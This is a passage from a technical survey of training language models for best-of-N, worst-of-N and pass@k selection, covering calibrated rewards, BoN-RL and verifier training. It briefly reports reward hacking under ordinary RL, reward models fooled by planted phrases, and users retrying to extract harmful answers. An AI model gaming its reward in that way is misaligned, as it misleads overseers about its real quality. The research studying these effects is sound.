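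Calibration puts scores for all prompts on the same scale. To see how far raw scores were from being calibrated, the researchers scored 100 reference answers to each of 10 prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. Calibrated scores would have fallen on a straight diagonal, but for most prompts the raw scores lay well away from it, and the deviation varied between prompts. The same gap in raw score can therefore separate a median answer from an excellent one on one prompt, and two middling answers on another.

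One hundred stored answers give a rough but usable estimate. With 95% probability, the estimates for all possible answers to a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values. The typical error for a single answer at the 90th percentile is about 0.03.

Suppose the policy writes three answers to the blue sky prompt, and they beat 50, 80 and 90 of the 100 stored answers:

| Stored answers beaten | Identity, $u$ | Logarithm, $\log u$ | Exponential, $e^{10u}$ |
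|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 148 |
| 80 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 2,981 |
| 90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 8,103 |

Under the identity, the step from 80 to 90 adds a third as much reward as the step from 50 to 80. Under the logarithm, the reward behind best-of-N distillation, it adds a quarter as much. Under the exponential, it adds 1.8 times as much. The absolute size of the numbers in the last column doesn't matter, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio $\Phi(u)/\beta$, which stays the same if both are divided by 1,000.

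The exponential also magnifies errors in the estimate. If an answer at the 90th percentile happens to beat 93 of the stored answers, its reward is 35% too high.

### Finding the transformation on a toy problem

Testing each transformation on a real language model would require a full training run. Calibration makes this unnecessary for many procedures, because the calibrated rewards of reference answers are always uniformly distributed, as long as exact repeats and ties are rare.

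A toy problem can therefore stand in for the real one. The reference policy draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the reward model's score is $u$ itself. Optimal training with $\Phi$ gives a new distribution over $u$ with density proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that one draw from this new policy is at most $u$. The best of $N$ draws is at most $u$ with probability $F(u)^N$, compared with $u^N$ for the reference policy, and the inference-time win rate is

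$$W^{\text{best-of-}N} = 1 - N\int_0^1 F(u)^N\,u^{N-1}\,du .$$

Neither this formula nor the one for the KL divergence depends on the language model or the reward model, so a transformation that works well on the toy problem should work equally well on any model, provided that training gets close to the optimum.

The argument covers procedures that depend only on how an answer ranks among the policy's own answers. Formally, $T$ must multiply each answer's probability by a function of its quantile $u$ under $\pi$, then normalize. For best-of-N, that function is proportional to $u^{N-1}$. The argument doesn't cover majority voting, which depends on which answers agree, or procedures that sample answers in proportion to an exponential of their raw scores.

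On the toy problem, Balashankar and colleagues can also solve the two coupled equations by going back and forth between them. For best-of-N, the best transformation has the slope

$$\Phi'(u) = N^2\,\big[\,u\,F(u)\,\big]^{N-1}.$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so $F(u) = u$. With $N = 4$, the slope is then 16 at the top and 0.25 at the median, so moving an answer up by one percentile is worth 64 times as much near the top as in the middle. As the policy improves, $F(u)$ falls below $u$ and this ratio grows.

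On the toy problem, the simple exponential $e^{5u}$ was almost as good as the solved transformation for best-of-2, and $e^{10u}$ was almost as good for best-of-4, so Balashankar and colleagues used exponentials in their experiments.

The formulas also show how much the choice matters. For the comparison below, $N$ is 4, and $\beta$ differs between the rows so that every policy ends up 0.64 nats from the reference policy, the same distance as best-of-4:

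| Transformation | Win rate, one answer each | Win rate, best-of-4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 80% | 83% |
| Logarithm | 80% | 80% |
| $e^{10u}$ | 74% | 90% |

The exponential gives up 6 points when each model answers once and gains 7 to 10 when both models use selection. The reason is visible in how much each transformation multiplies the probability of an answer at a given quantile:

| Quantile | Identity | Logarithm | $e^{10u}$ |
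|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 3.03 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| 1.00 | 4.95 | 4.00 | 14.5 |

Under the exponential transformation, an answer that beats 80% of reference answers becomes less likely than before. Such an answer would improve a chatbot that replies once, but it is rarely the best of four. The policy can drift only a limited distance from the reference model, so training raises the probability of only the top 15% of answers, and especially the top few percent. The policy still produces many ordinary answers, which the selection step discards.

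### Defending against the worst of several answers

The same method can also protect against worst-of-N, where someone keeps retrying until the model produces a harmful answer. Here the score measures harmlessness, and a good average gives little protection because that person needs only one harmful answer.

The best transformation now has its steepest slope at the bottom:

$$\Phi'(u) = N^2\,\big[(1-u)(1-F(u))\big]^{N-1}.$$

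Balashankar and colleagues approximate it with a negative exponential, $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4, where $u$ is the fraction of the 100 stored answers that an answer beats. The reward is −0.90 for an answer that beats one stored answer, −0.37 for one that beats 10, and −0.007 for one that beats 50. Going from 1 to 10 raises the reward more than going from 10 to 50, and improvements above the median barely change it. As a result, training concentrates on removing the worst answers.

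At the same 0.64 nats, the toy formulas give a worst-of-4 win rate of 97% for the negative exponential, 95% for the logarithm and 92% for the identity. The logarithm does well because it is also steep near zero, so a model distilled from best-of-N already has much of this protection against bad answers. With $e^{10u}$, the win rate is only 70%. A transformation used to tune a model for best-of-4 on some quality is therefore unlikely to make its worst answers much better.

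These win rates are relative, so a policy can win 97% of such comparisons and still give harmful answers if the reference policy's worst answers are worse. Calibration also gives the same reward to every answer that scores below all 100 stored ones, whether it is mildly or severely harmful. Someone who retries hundreds of times is likely to get such an answer. The whole defence also depends on the reward model recognising harm.

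### Results against distillation

Balashankar and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on three tasks: Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and summaries of Reddit posts. They also based the reward models on PaLM-2 S, but used one based on the larger PaLM-2 M to determine which answers won. They compared CTRL with BOND, BoNBoN, IPO and ordinary PPO on uncalibrated rewards. For each method, they varied $\beta$ to measure how the win rate changed with KL divergence.

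| Task | Procedure applied to both models | Transformation | Largest gain over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | $e^{10u}$ | 3 points |
| Reddit summaries | Best-of-4 | $e^{10u}$ | 8 points |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | $-e^{-10u}$ | 5 points |

These are the largest differences anywhere on the curves, so a typical gain is smaller. Balashankar and colleagues claimed improvements of 8–12% for best-of-N and 4–9% for worst-of-N in an earlier version of the paper. The version they published in 2025 gives 3–8% for the two together.

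BOND and BoNBoN train for single answers, so a test with selection doesn't measure what they were trained to do. But even without selection, with the identity transformation and one answer per model, CTRL beat the rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and roughly tied with the best of them on summaries. The choice of target can't explain much of that lead, since in theory the identity and the logarithm give almost the same single-answer win rate. Better quantile estimates or more effective optimization probably explain it. Balashankar and colleagues credit calibration, and they also found that it made reward models harder to mislead with planted phrases.

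If CTRL simply trains better, that could explain part of its lead under best-of-4 too. A comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each answer relative to others the policy writes for the same prompt, helps to separate this effect from any specific benefit to selection. The researchers gave GRPO 100 answers per prompt and matched the total number of scored answers. The two methods performed about equally when each model answered once, but CTRL was ahead under best-of-4. A transformation that helps selection specifically should produce this pattern.

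The toy problem also predicted which exponential would work best. On helpfulness, $e^{5u}$ did better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4. Both beat every method outside the CTRL family at $N = 2$, 4 and 32, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact number of draws in advance. On helpfulness and summaries, the gains were larger at $N = 32$ than at $N = 4$. The exponentials also beat those methods under rewind-and-repeat, with a limit of 32 draws and a threshold at the reference policy's 85th percentile.

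How much to trust gains of this size depends on the judge, which agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, about as often as human raters agree with each other on these tasks. Random mistakes would make real differences look smaller. If the judge were wrong 23% of the time, a true gain of 5 points would appear as 2.7. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. The judge and the training reward model belong to the same model family and were trained on the same preference data, so they may overrate the same answers. A policy that learns to produce such answers would then appear to improve without doing so. The paper reports no human ratings, which would have settled this.

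The evidence is also narrow. Every result comes from PaLM 2, a model family from 2023. The tasks are conversation and summarisation, with no test on long reasoning or on problems with checkable answers.

### Calibrated rewards without a selection step

A separate group has tested calibration on other models, although only for single answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the uniform distribution of calibrated rewards to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. They rearrange the exact solution of the standard objective:

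$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - \beta \log Z .$$

If $Z$ were known, a developer could take any stored answer, compute the right-hand side, and train the model by least squares until the left-hand side matched it. With raw scores, $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference answers, and a few rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Earlier methods avoid the problem by training on pairs of answers, so that $Z$ cancels out. With calibrated rewards,

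$$Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

for every prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, the method aims to make an answer at the 90th percentile 3.7 times as likely as before and to leave one at the 77th percentile unchanged.

On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, which turns the same rewards into pairs of better and worse answers, reached 30.2%. In conversation, the method slightly outperformed the best rival on the Llama model and roughly tied with it on Mistral 7B. These results suggest that calibration is useful in its own right and doesn't depend on PaLM 2.

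Matrenok and colleagues also needed far fewer stored answers, with their best conversational models using only one or three per prompt. Storing more barely helped when the training answers came from a stronger model, because those answers were better than almost everything the reference policy generated. When the reference policy itself produced the training answers, performance kept rising with the number of stored answers.

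This saving doesn't carry over to selection-aware training. With one stored answer, the calibrated reward is 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, so all increasing transformations of it are the same up to scale and an added constant. This means $e^{10u}$ can't favour the top answers more than the identity does. Distinguishing the 80th percentile from the 90th takes dozens of stored answers.

In preliminary tests, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm worked slightly worse than the plain quantile. Theory predicts almost no difference at the small values of $\beta$ they used, but training rarely reaches the optimum, and a transformation can also affect how easy it is to reach.

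### Rewards that depend on the trained policy

A fixed transformation avoids the circular dependence between reward and policy, but only for rank-based procedures and win rates. Two papers from 2026 address the dependence more directly.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) first consider a model that answers once. They show that the KL penalty limits how far training can improve a policy when the reference policy strongly favors answers that users dislike. In their example, the reference policy gives the preferred answer only 10% of the time. That answer has a benefit of 2 to the user, and the other has a benefit of 1. With $\beta = 1$, training on these true values raises the preferred answer's probability only to 23%. Training on exaggerated rewards of 3 and 0 raises it to 69%, which increases the user's average benefit from 1.23 to 1.69.

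They then look for the best reward between 0 and a maximum $B$, which limits how far the policy can drift. This reward is $B$ for every answer that scores above a threshold and 0 for every answer that scores below it. The threshold equals the average true score of the policy trained on this reward. This definition is circular, like the InfAlign equations, but it reduces to a single equation with exactly one solution. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold for each prompt from samples of the reference policy. They tested the idea on methods that steer a model as it generates text, without changing its weights. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as the baselines' in more than 66% of comparisons on average.

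Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, keep the selection step and recompute the transformed reward throughout training. At each update the policy writes several answers to a prompt, eight in their experiments, and those answers serve as an estimate of the current policy. For best-of-N with raw scores between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the reward of an answer is

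$$\tilde r(y) = -\int_{r(y)}^{r_{\max}} N\,C_\pi(s)^{N-1}\,ds ,$$

where $C_\pi(s)$ is the fraction of the policy's own answers that score at most $s$. This is again a derivative: it measures how the average score of the selected answer would change if the policy wrote $y$ more often.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $N = 4$. Replacing the integral with a sum over these answers gives rewards of −2.25, −2.19, −1.69 and 0. The original scores are evenly spaced, but the gap between the best and second-best answers takes up three quarters of the range of the new rewards. The developers can pass these rewards to ordinary GRPO, which is otherwise unchanged.

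The method uses raw scores, so a large improvement counts for more than a narrow one, whereas a win rate ignores the size of the improvement. Sriraman and Block list as an open problem a framework that unites expected reward and win rate. Takakura and colleagues allow either measure in training. Their objective also covers procedures that depend on raw scores, and it can combine several procedures at once.

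They also provide a convergence guarantee, which the general InfAlign equations lack. For best-of-N, the objective has a single best policy, and idealized updates approach it exponentially fast. With sampled answers, the squared error in the reward shrinks in proportion to the number of answers per prompt, regardless of their length. The proof doesn't extend to worst-of-N, whose objective has a less convenient shape, but the algorithm can still run on it.

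Recomputing the reward should matter most once the policy has moved far from the reference policy, because a fixed exponential doesn't adjust as $F(u)$ changes. Whether it matters in practice is unknown, because Takakura and colleagues compared their method only with standard GRPO, which ignores selection, and not with CTRL.

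## Training through selection by an imperfect verifier

In *InfAlign*, the reward model that selects the answer also supplies the reward for training. If it overrates some answers, training makes those answers more common. Chow and colleagues use two scores instead. A learned verifier $r$ picks the answer, as it will when the model is in use, and training maximises the true reward $R$ of the answer it picks:

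$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}$ is best-of-N applied to the policy being trained, so it changes as the policy does. The method suits maths problems because an answer key supplies $R$ during training, but users bring problems without one, so a learned verifier has to choose among the candidates.

### Getting a gradient past the selection step

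Best-of-N ends with an argmax, which returns the highest-scoring candidate. The argmax has no useful derivative, because a tiny change to one score either has no effect or changes which candidate is returned. Sampling text has no derivative either, but REINFORCE avoids this problem by using only the gradient of the answer's log-probability. With selection, the log-probability of *returning* an answer also depends on everything else the policy might have written.

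One option is to give all $N$ candidates the selected answer's reward and apply REINFORCE to each. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because at $N=32$ the 31 rejected answers get the same credit as the selected one. Another option is to replace the argmax with a smooth substitute, but Chow and colleagues avoid this because it adds approximation error and a lot of computation.

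They rely instead on Gui and colleagues' result that best-of-N is almost the same as the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y) \approx \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda_N Q_\pi(y)}}{Z_\pi}.$$

$Q_\pi(y)$ is the fraction of the current policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. The constant $\lambda_N$ gives the right-hand side the same KL divergence as best-of-N. Its numerical value is about 4.9 for $N=4$, 17 for $N=16$ and 33 for $N=32$. The approximation is rough at small $N$. For $N=4$, it makes the top answer 4.95 times as likely as before, while best-of-N makes it 4 times as likely. For $N=32$, the corresponding factors are 33 and 32.

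The exact best-of-N formula also contains no argmax, as Dai and Du note, but its gradient requires dividing by an estimated quantile. The gradient of the exponential form has a constant in place of that division.

The logarithm of the approximation is $\log\pi(y) + \lambda_N Q_\pi(y) - \log Z_\pi$. Since $Q_\pi$ is an average over the policy's own answers, REINFORCE can differentiate it. Leaving out $Z_\pi$ for now, the gradient is

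$$g(y) = \nabla\log\pi(y) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(y')>r(y)\}\,\nabla\log\pi(y')\big].$$

To make best-of-N return $y$ more often, the policy can either generate $y$ more often or generate fewer of the answers that the verifier ranks above $y$.

### BoN-SFT: learning from expert answers

Chow and colleagues' supervised method, BoN-SFT, needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of expert answers but no true reward. It maximises the probability that best-of-N returns the expert's answer. The gradient is

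$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[g(y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}}\,[g(y)],$$

where the second average comes from $Z_\pi$. At each step, the developers draw $N$ answers to a training prompt and let the verifier pick one. The update then pulls up the expert answer and pushes down the picked one. The two parts cancel when the selected answers have the same distribution as the expert answers, even if the policy's typical answer is still worse.

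If the verifier gives the expert answer a top score, almost no other answer outranks it, and its contribution to the update is close to ordinary imitation. If the verifier gives it a mediocre score, the correction in $g$ also lowers the probability of the many answers that score higher. This suppresses answers that the verifier overrates, but it can also suppress answers that are better than the expert's, because BoN-SFT has no true reward to tell them apart.

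### BoN-RL: learning from the true reward

The reinforcement learning version, BoN-RL, does have that information:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}}\big[(R(y)-b)\,g(y)\big],$$

where $b$ is the average true reward of selected answers to the prompt. If the selected answer is correct, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of everything the verifier would have ranked above it. If the selected answer is wrong, both parts change sign. The update then raises every answer that would have displaced it, including wrong ones.

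The errors largely cancel over many draws. Training reinforces or discourages each selected answer according to its true reward, and the correction subtracts the reward of the answers that it would displace.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a maths problem, and the verifier ranks polished wrong answers above correct ones. The exact gradient for best-of-4, which BoN-RL approximates, gives these signals:

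| Kind of answer | Verifier's ranking | Probability | Signal from ordinary RL on $R$ | Signal for best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | Highest | 10% | −0.30 | −2.11 |
| Correct | Middle | 30% | +0.70 | +0.81 |
| Plainly wrong | Lowest | 60% | −0.30 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats plainly wrong answers and polished wrong answers alike. Training through the verifier strongly discourages polished errors but barely discourages plain ones, which selection usually discards. Here, best-of-4 is right 52.7% of the time. Turning one percentage point of polished errors into plain errors raises this accuracy by 2.1 points, while turning one point of plain errors into correct answers raises it by only 0.8 points.

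When the verifier is the true reward, developers can differentiate the exact formula. Ousherovitch and Tewari find that an answer's signal is then proportional to the probability that all $N-1$ competing draws are strictly worse. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares its training method with earlier best-of-N methods, including an unbiased gradient estimate and a simpler rule, credited to Chow and colleagues, that rewards only the best candidate.

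### Results on maths and code

Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For maths, they trained on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested on 500 others. The verifier was a separate Gemma 2B model that predicted whether a solution was correct. It had been trained on solutions from the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the solutions it scored differed from its training data, which may have added to its errors.

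They tested several versions of BoN-RL. BoN-RL-V selects with the learned verifier, and BoN-RL-S selects with the answer key. BoN-RLB also uses the answer key but replaces the exponential approximation with an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards, which gives harder problems more weight. BoN-RLB(P) does the same using only correct answers. The best results on the 2B model were:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | After training for best-of-N |
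|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one answer | 22% | – | 26% (BoN-RL-V) |
| MATH, best-of-32 with the learned verifier | 26.8% | – | 30.8% (BoN-RL-V) |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | slightly lower | 67.0% (BoN-RL-S) |
| HumanEval (programming), pass@16 | 61.6% | 59.8% | 67.1% (BoN-RLB(P)) |

The programming experiment trained the model on a different set of problems, MBPP. It also shows that ignoring selection can hurt performance, since ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse at solving a problem within 16 attempts than it was before training.

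BoN-RL-V raised single-answer accuracy and best-of-32 accuracy by about the same amount. Selection added about five points both before and after training, so the model did not become better specifically at using selection. Chow and colleagues suggest that drawing 32 candidates during training helped to find better answers, which then improved accuracy at every $N$. They tested 4, 8, 16 and 32 training candidates, and 32 worked best.

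Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly at best-of-N on MATH, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Comparing it with BoN-RL-V is not quite fair, because the ordinary run used the verifier's score as its reward, while BoN-RL-V also had the answer key. BoN-RL-S is a better comparison because it had the answer key too. It improved best-of-N accuracy over the starting model but did substantially worse than BoN-RL-V.

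Chow and colleagues conclude that training with the verifier used at test time is critical. The three-answer example suggests why. An exact selector never returns a polished wrong answer when a correct one is available, so training with it does not specifically discourage polished errors. The model keeps producing them, and the learned verifier picks them at test time. But BoN-RL-V barely improved pass@N, because it adapts the policy to one verifier's mistakes instead of increasing the number of problems the policy can solve.

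BoN-SFT gave weaker results. Ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini's correct solutions made the 2B model significantly worse. BoN-SFT avoided much of this damage, especially with 32 candidates, but Chow and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning for a substantial improvement over the starting model.

Four kinds of distillation from 16 samples per problem improved best-of-N accuracy, but less than BoN-RL-V did. They trained the model on the verifier's top choice, all 16 samples, samples drawn in proportion to their scores, or the majority answer. BoN-RL-V also kept drawing new samples as the policy changed and had access to the true reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training through selection.

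The pass@32 gain depended on the training setup. With 16 training candidates, BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) reached 60%, BoN-RL-S 58% and STaR 55%, so none beat the starting model's 60.0%. With 32 candidates, BoN-RL-S did best, and BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) became less stable.

Chow and colleagues blame the growing imbalance between BoN-RLB's weights for correct and wrong answers. A sign discrepancy may also have contributed, since their derivation adds the term for wrong answers while their written algorithm subtracts it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also subtracts the term, but uses a different weight. On any one problem, Chow and colleagues' two versions update the model in the same average direction, but if the model fails with probability $p$, subtracting makes the average update $(1+p)/(1-p)$ times as large, or 19 times at $p = 0.9$. If their code followed the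 written algorithm, training would therefore have concentrated heavily on the hardest problems.

The 9B model showed the same pattern after training with eight candidates. BoN-RL-V had the highest best-of-N accuracy, BoN-RL-S had the highest pass@N, and both were substantially better than the starting model. The gains in pass@N carried over to two maths benchmarks outside the training data, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey, at both model sizes. The 2B models trained at temperature 1.0 kept their advantage at temperatures 0.1 and 1.5.

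### How temperature and N interact

A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied, but also makes more of them bad. Chow and colleagues measured the trade-off on MATH before any fine-tuning. With an exact test, pass@N always rises with $N$, and they fitted it with

$$\text{pass@}N \approx \exp\!\big(a\,N^{b}\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers that depend on the temperature. The best temperature rises with $N$, since a larger number of attempts leaves more room for exploration.

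Fitting the law to the 2B model's 22% at $N=1$ and 60% at $N=32$ gives $a \approx -1.51$ and $b \approx -0.31$. The fitted curve would reach the 67% achieved with BoN-RL-S at about 70 samples. If the law holds that far, BoN-RL-S helped about as much as slightly more than doubling the number of attempts.

With the learned verifier, lower temperatures generally worked better, and accuracy was highest at a moderate $N$. At high temperatures, accuracy fell quickly as $N$ grew. At very low ones it kept improving. The earlier three-answer example reproduces the peak:

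| $N$ | Accuracy with the learned verifier | pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 53% | 76% |
| 16 | 19% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 3% | over 99.9% |

The first few extra draws help because they are likely to include a correct answer. Further draws mostly raise the chance of including a polished wrong answer, and the verifier will select it if even one appears. Real verifiers are rarely this consistent in their mistakes, and the 2B model's best-of-32 accuracy was still above its single-answer accuracy. Accuracy declined less with a 9B policy and verifier.

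The best settings also varied by problem. A low temperature with almost any $N$ worked well on easy problems, while hard ones needed a high temperature and many samples. Fitted curves could predict the best $N$ at temperatures left out of the fit, with a negligible loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit by tuning temperature and $N$, without any training.

### Using distillation to make the training cheaper

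Each update in these methods requires $N$ new answers per prompt, which the algorithm uses only once. Chow and colleagues propose using distillation to reduce this sampling. They would train a second policy to imitate best-of-N sampling from the main policy by minimising only the reverse KL divergence, whereas BOND combines the reverse and forward divergences. The BoN-SFT update would then use one sample from the second policy instead of the best of $N$ samples. Training would alternate between the two policies, because the distribution to imitate changes whenever the main policy does.

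Distillation would supply the training samples, while users would still get the best of $N$ answers from the main policy. This is justified by contrastive divergence, an older method that trains energy-based models with approximate samples. Training can still reach an optimum if the approximate gradient keeps pointing in a direction that increases the objective.

Chow and colleagues report no experiment with this scheme. Its main risk is that the second policy lags behind its target, which keeps changing. Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues attributed their failed distillation in robot control to this problem. Reverse KL could also make the second policy miss some of the answers that best-of-N returns, and training would then not push the main policy away from those answers. The saving depends on how often the second policy needs retraining.

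### Training the verifier as well

BoN-RL trains the policy to work around a fixed verifier's mistakes. Other researchers improve the verifier, alone or together with the policy.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains the verifier on the policy's own best-of-N candidates, pairing correct and wrong answers to the same prompt. This improved selection but lowered the verifier's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A developer choosing a verifier for best-of-N should therefore test it on the policy's own candidates. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among candidate solutions. The trained model consistently beat majority voting, including on candidates from the frozen original model.

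A verifier fitted to a policy's old answers can become outdated when the policy changes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes training the two together as a remedy for verifiers trained on poor samples. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training the policy and training the verifier. For several updates, the policy generates step-by-step solutions and learns partly from the verifier's judgement of each step. The policy then stays fixed while the verifier learns to judge its current solutions.

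A single model can also be both solver and verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking answers made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a verifier and then a policy. The verifier accepts a solution or rejects it with written feedback, the policy revises it, and the loop repeats. The verifier learns by on-policy distillation from a copy of itself that can see the reference solution, because seeing the solution makes errors easier to find. They then freeze the verifier and train the policy inside the loop, rewarding it when the final answer is correct.

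A Qwen3-8B model had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training it in the loop raised its first-attempt accuracy, with no verifier present, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard maths problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning gave no gain.

Most of this improvement did not require a better verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the policy checked its own work during training, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The choice of verifier mattered more when the policy kept revising its answers after training. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 39.4% with self-checking and 43.3% with the trained verifier.

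## Training for several attempts at a checkable task

When an exact test selects the candidate, there is no learned verifier that could choose wrongly. Developers can therefore train directly for pass@k, and the gradient has a simple form.

### How extra attempts reweight the problems

Differentiating $\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$ with respect to the model's parameters, where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt, gives

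$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p .$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness follows $\nabla p$. Training for $k$ attempts multiplies each problem's ordinary gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. This weight is also the exchange rate between the two measures: when it is 3.8, raising $p$ by one percentage point raises pass@k by about 3.8 points. For $k=8$:

| Success rate of one attempt | pass@8 | Weight |
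|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 3.8 |
| 0.26 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | over 99.99% | 0.0000008 |

Problems that the model solves less than about a quarter of the time get more weight than in ordinary training, and easier ones get less. A problem it solves half the time gets almost none. Problems it almost never solves get the most weight, but the model still learns little from them because it rarely writes a correct answer.

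On any single problem, pass@k rises whenever $p$ does, so the exact gradient points in the same direction for every $k$. The objective doesn't reward variety itself. A model with one method that works in half of its attempts scores the same as a model with ten methods that each produce the correct answer in 5% of all attempts. Training for pass@k tends to preserve variety because it stops raising $p$ on problems that the model already solves often enough.

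### Crediting the attempt that made the difference

$p$ is unknown during training, so the program has to work from samples. Giving all $k$ answers the reward of the best one would again be correct on average but noisy.

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give each answer credit only for what it adds. The credit is the best reward in the group minus the best reward without that answer:

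$$A_i = \max(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \max_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on answer $i$, so the gradient estimate remains correct on average. With right-or-wrong rewards, an answer gets credit only if it is the only correct one in its group. A group has exactly one correct answer with probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is highest when $p = 1/k$. With $k=8$, 39% of groups provide a signal when the model solves the problem one time in eight, but only 3% do when it solves the problem half the time.

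They also tried subtracting the group's average credit, which gives the wrong answers in such a group negative credit. They call this version biased because the average depends on the answer it is subtracted from. The bias is mild. Their derivation shows that the new objective is the average best reward when one answer is left out, which in expectation is pass@(k−1), so with eight samples this version trains for seven attempts.

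The main test used Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with $k=8$. TACO is a separate programming benchmark.

| Algorithm | Trained for | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@10 | CodeContests pass@100 | TACO (hard) pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | One attempt | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 11.8 |
| Policy gradient | pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 18.0 |
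| PPO | One attempt | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 11.1 |
| PPO | pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 18.7 |
| PPO | pass@8, biased version | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 | 21.3 |

The table has no error bars, but the gains at 10 and 100 attempts are large and appear with both algorithms and on both benchmarks.

Results on maths depended on how hard the problems were for the model. The 70B model already solved about 90% of the MATH training problems within four attempts, which left little to learn from, and ordinary training did just as well. On HARP, a harder collection, training for pass@4 clearly helped, although Tang and colleagues measured this only on the training problems. An 8B model trained for pass@4 on MATH was slightly ahead on the training problems, but ordinary training did well on the test set. Ordinary training makes more updates that have any effect, and Tang and colleagues suspect this compensated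 for its less suitable objective.

### Drawing more samples than attempts

Tang and colleagues' method requires the number of answers sampled per problem to equal the number of attempts the model is trained for. If developers sample 16 answers and two are correct, the model learns nothing from any of the 16.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove this restriction. From $n$ samples, they consider every possible group of $k$, calculate the leave-one-out credit within each group, and average. A correct answer's credit is then proportional to the share of its groups in which no other answer is correct. With $n = 16$:

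| Correct answers among the 16 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups, training for 8 attempts | 100% | 53% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Share of groups, training for 16 attempts | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the program has sorted the answers by reward, it can count the groups of eight in which each answer ranks highest without listing all 12,870 groups. This takes negligible time compared with generating text. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than $k$ samples.

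The experiments used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, trained with 16 samples per problem. For programming, the models were trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. The experiments also used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@16.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Trained for 8 attempts | Trained for 16 attempts (Tang and colleagues' method) |
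|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 19.5 / 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 48.2 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 34.4 / 66.4 |
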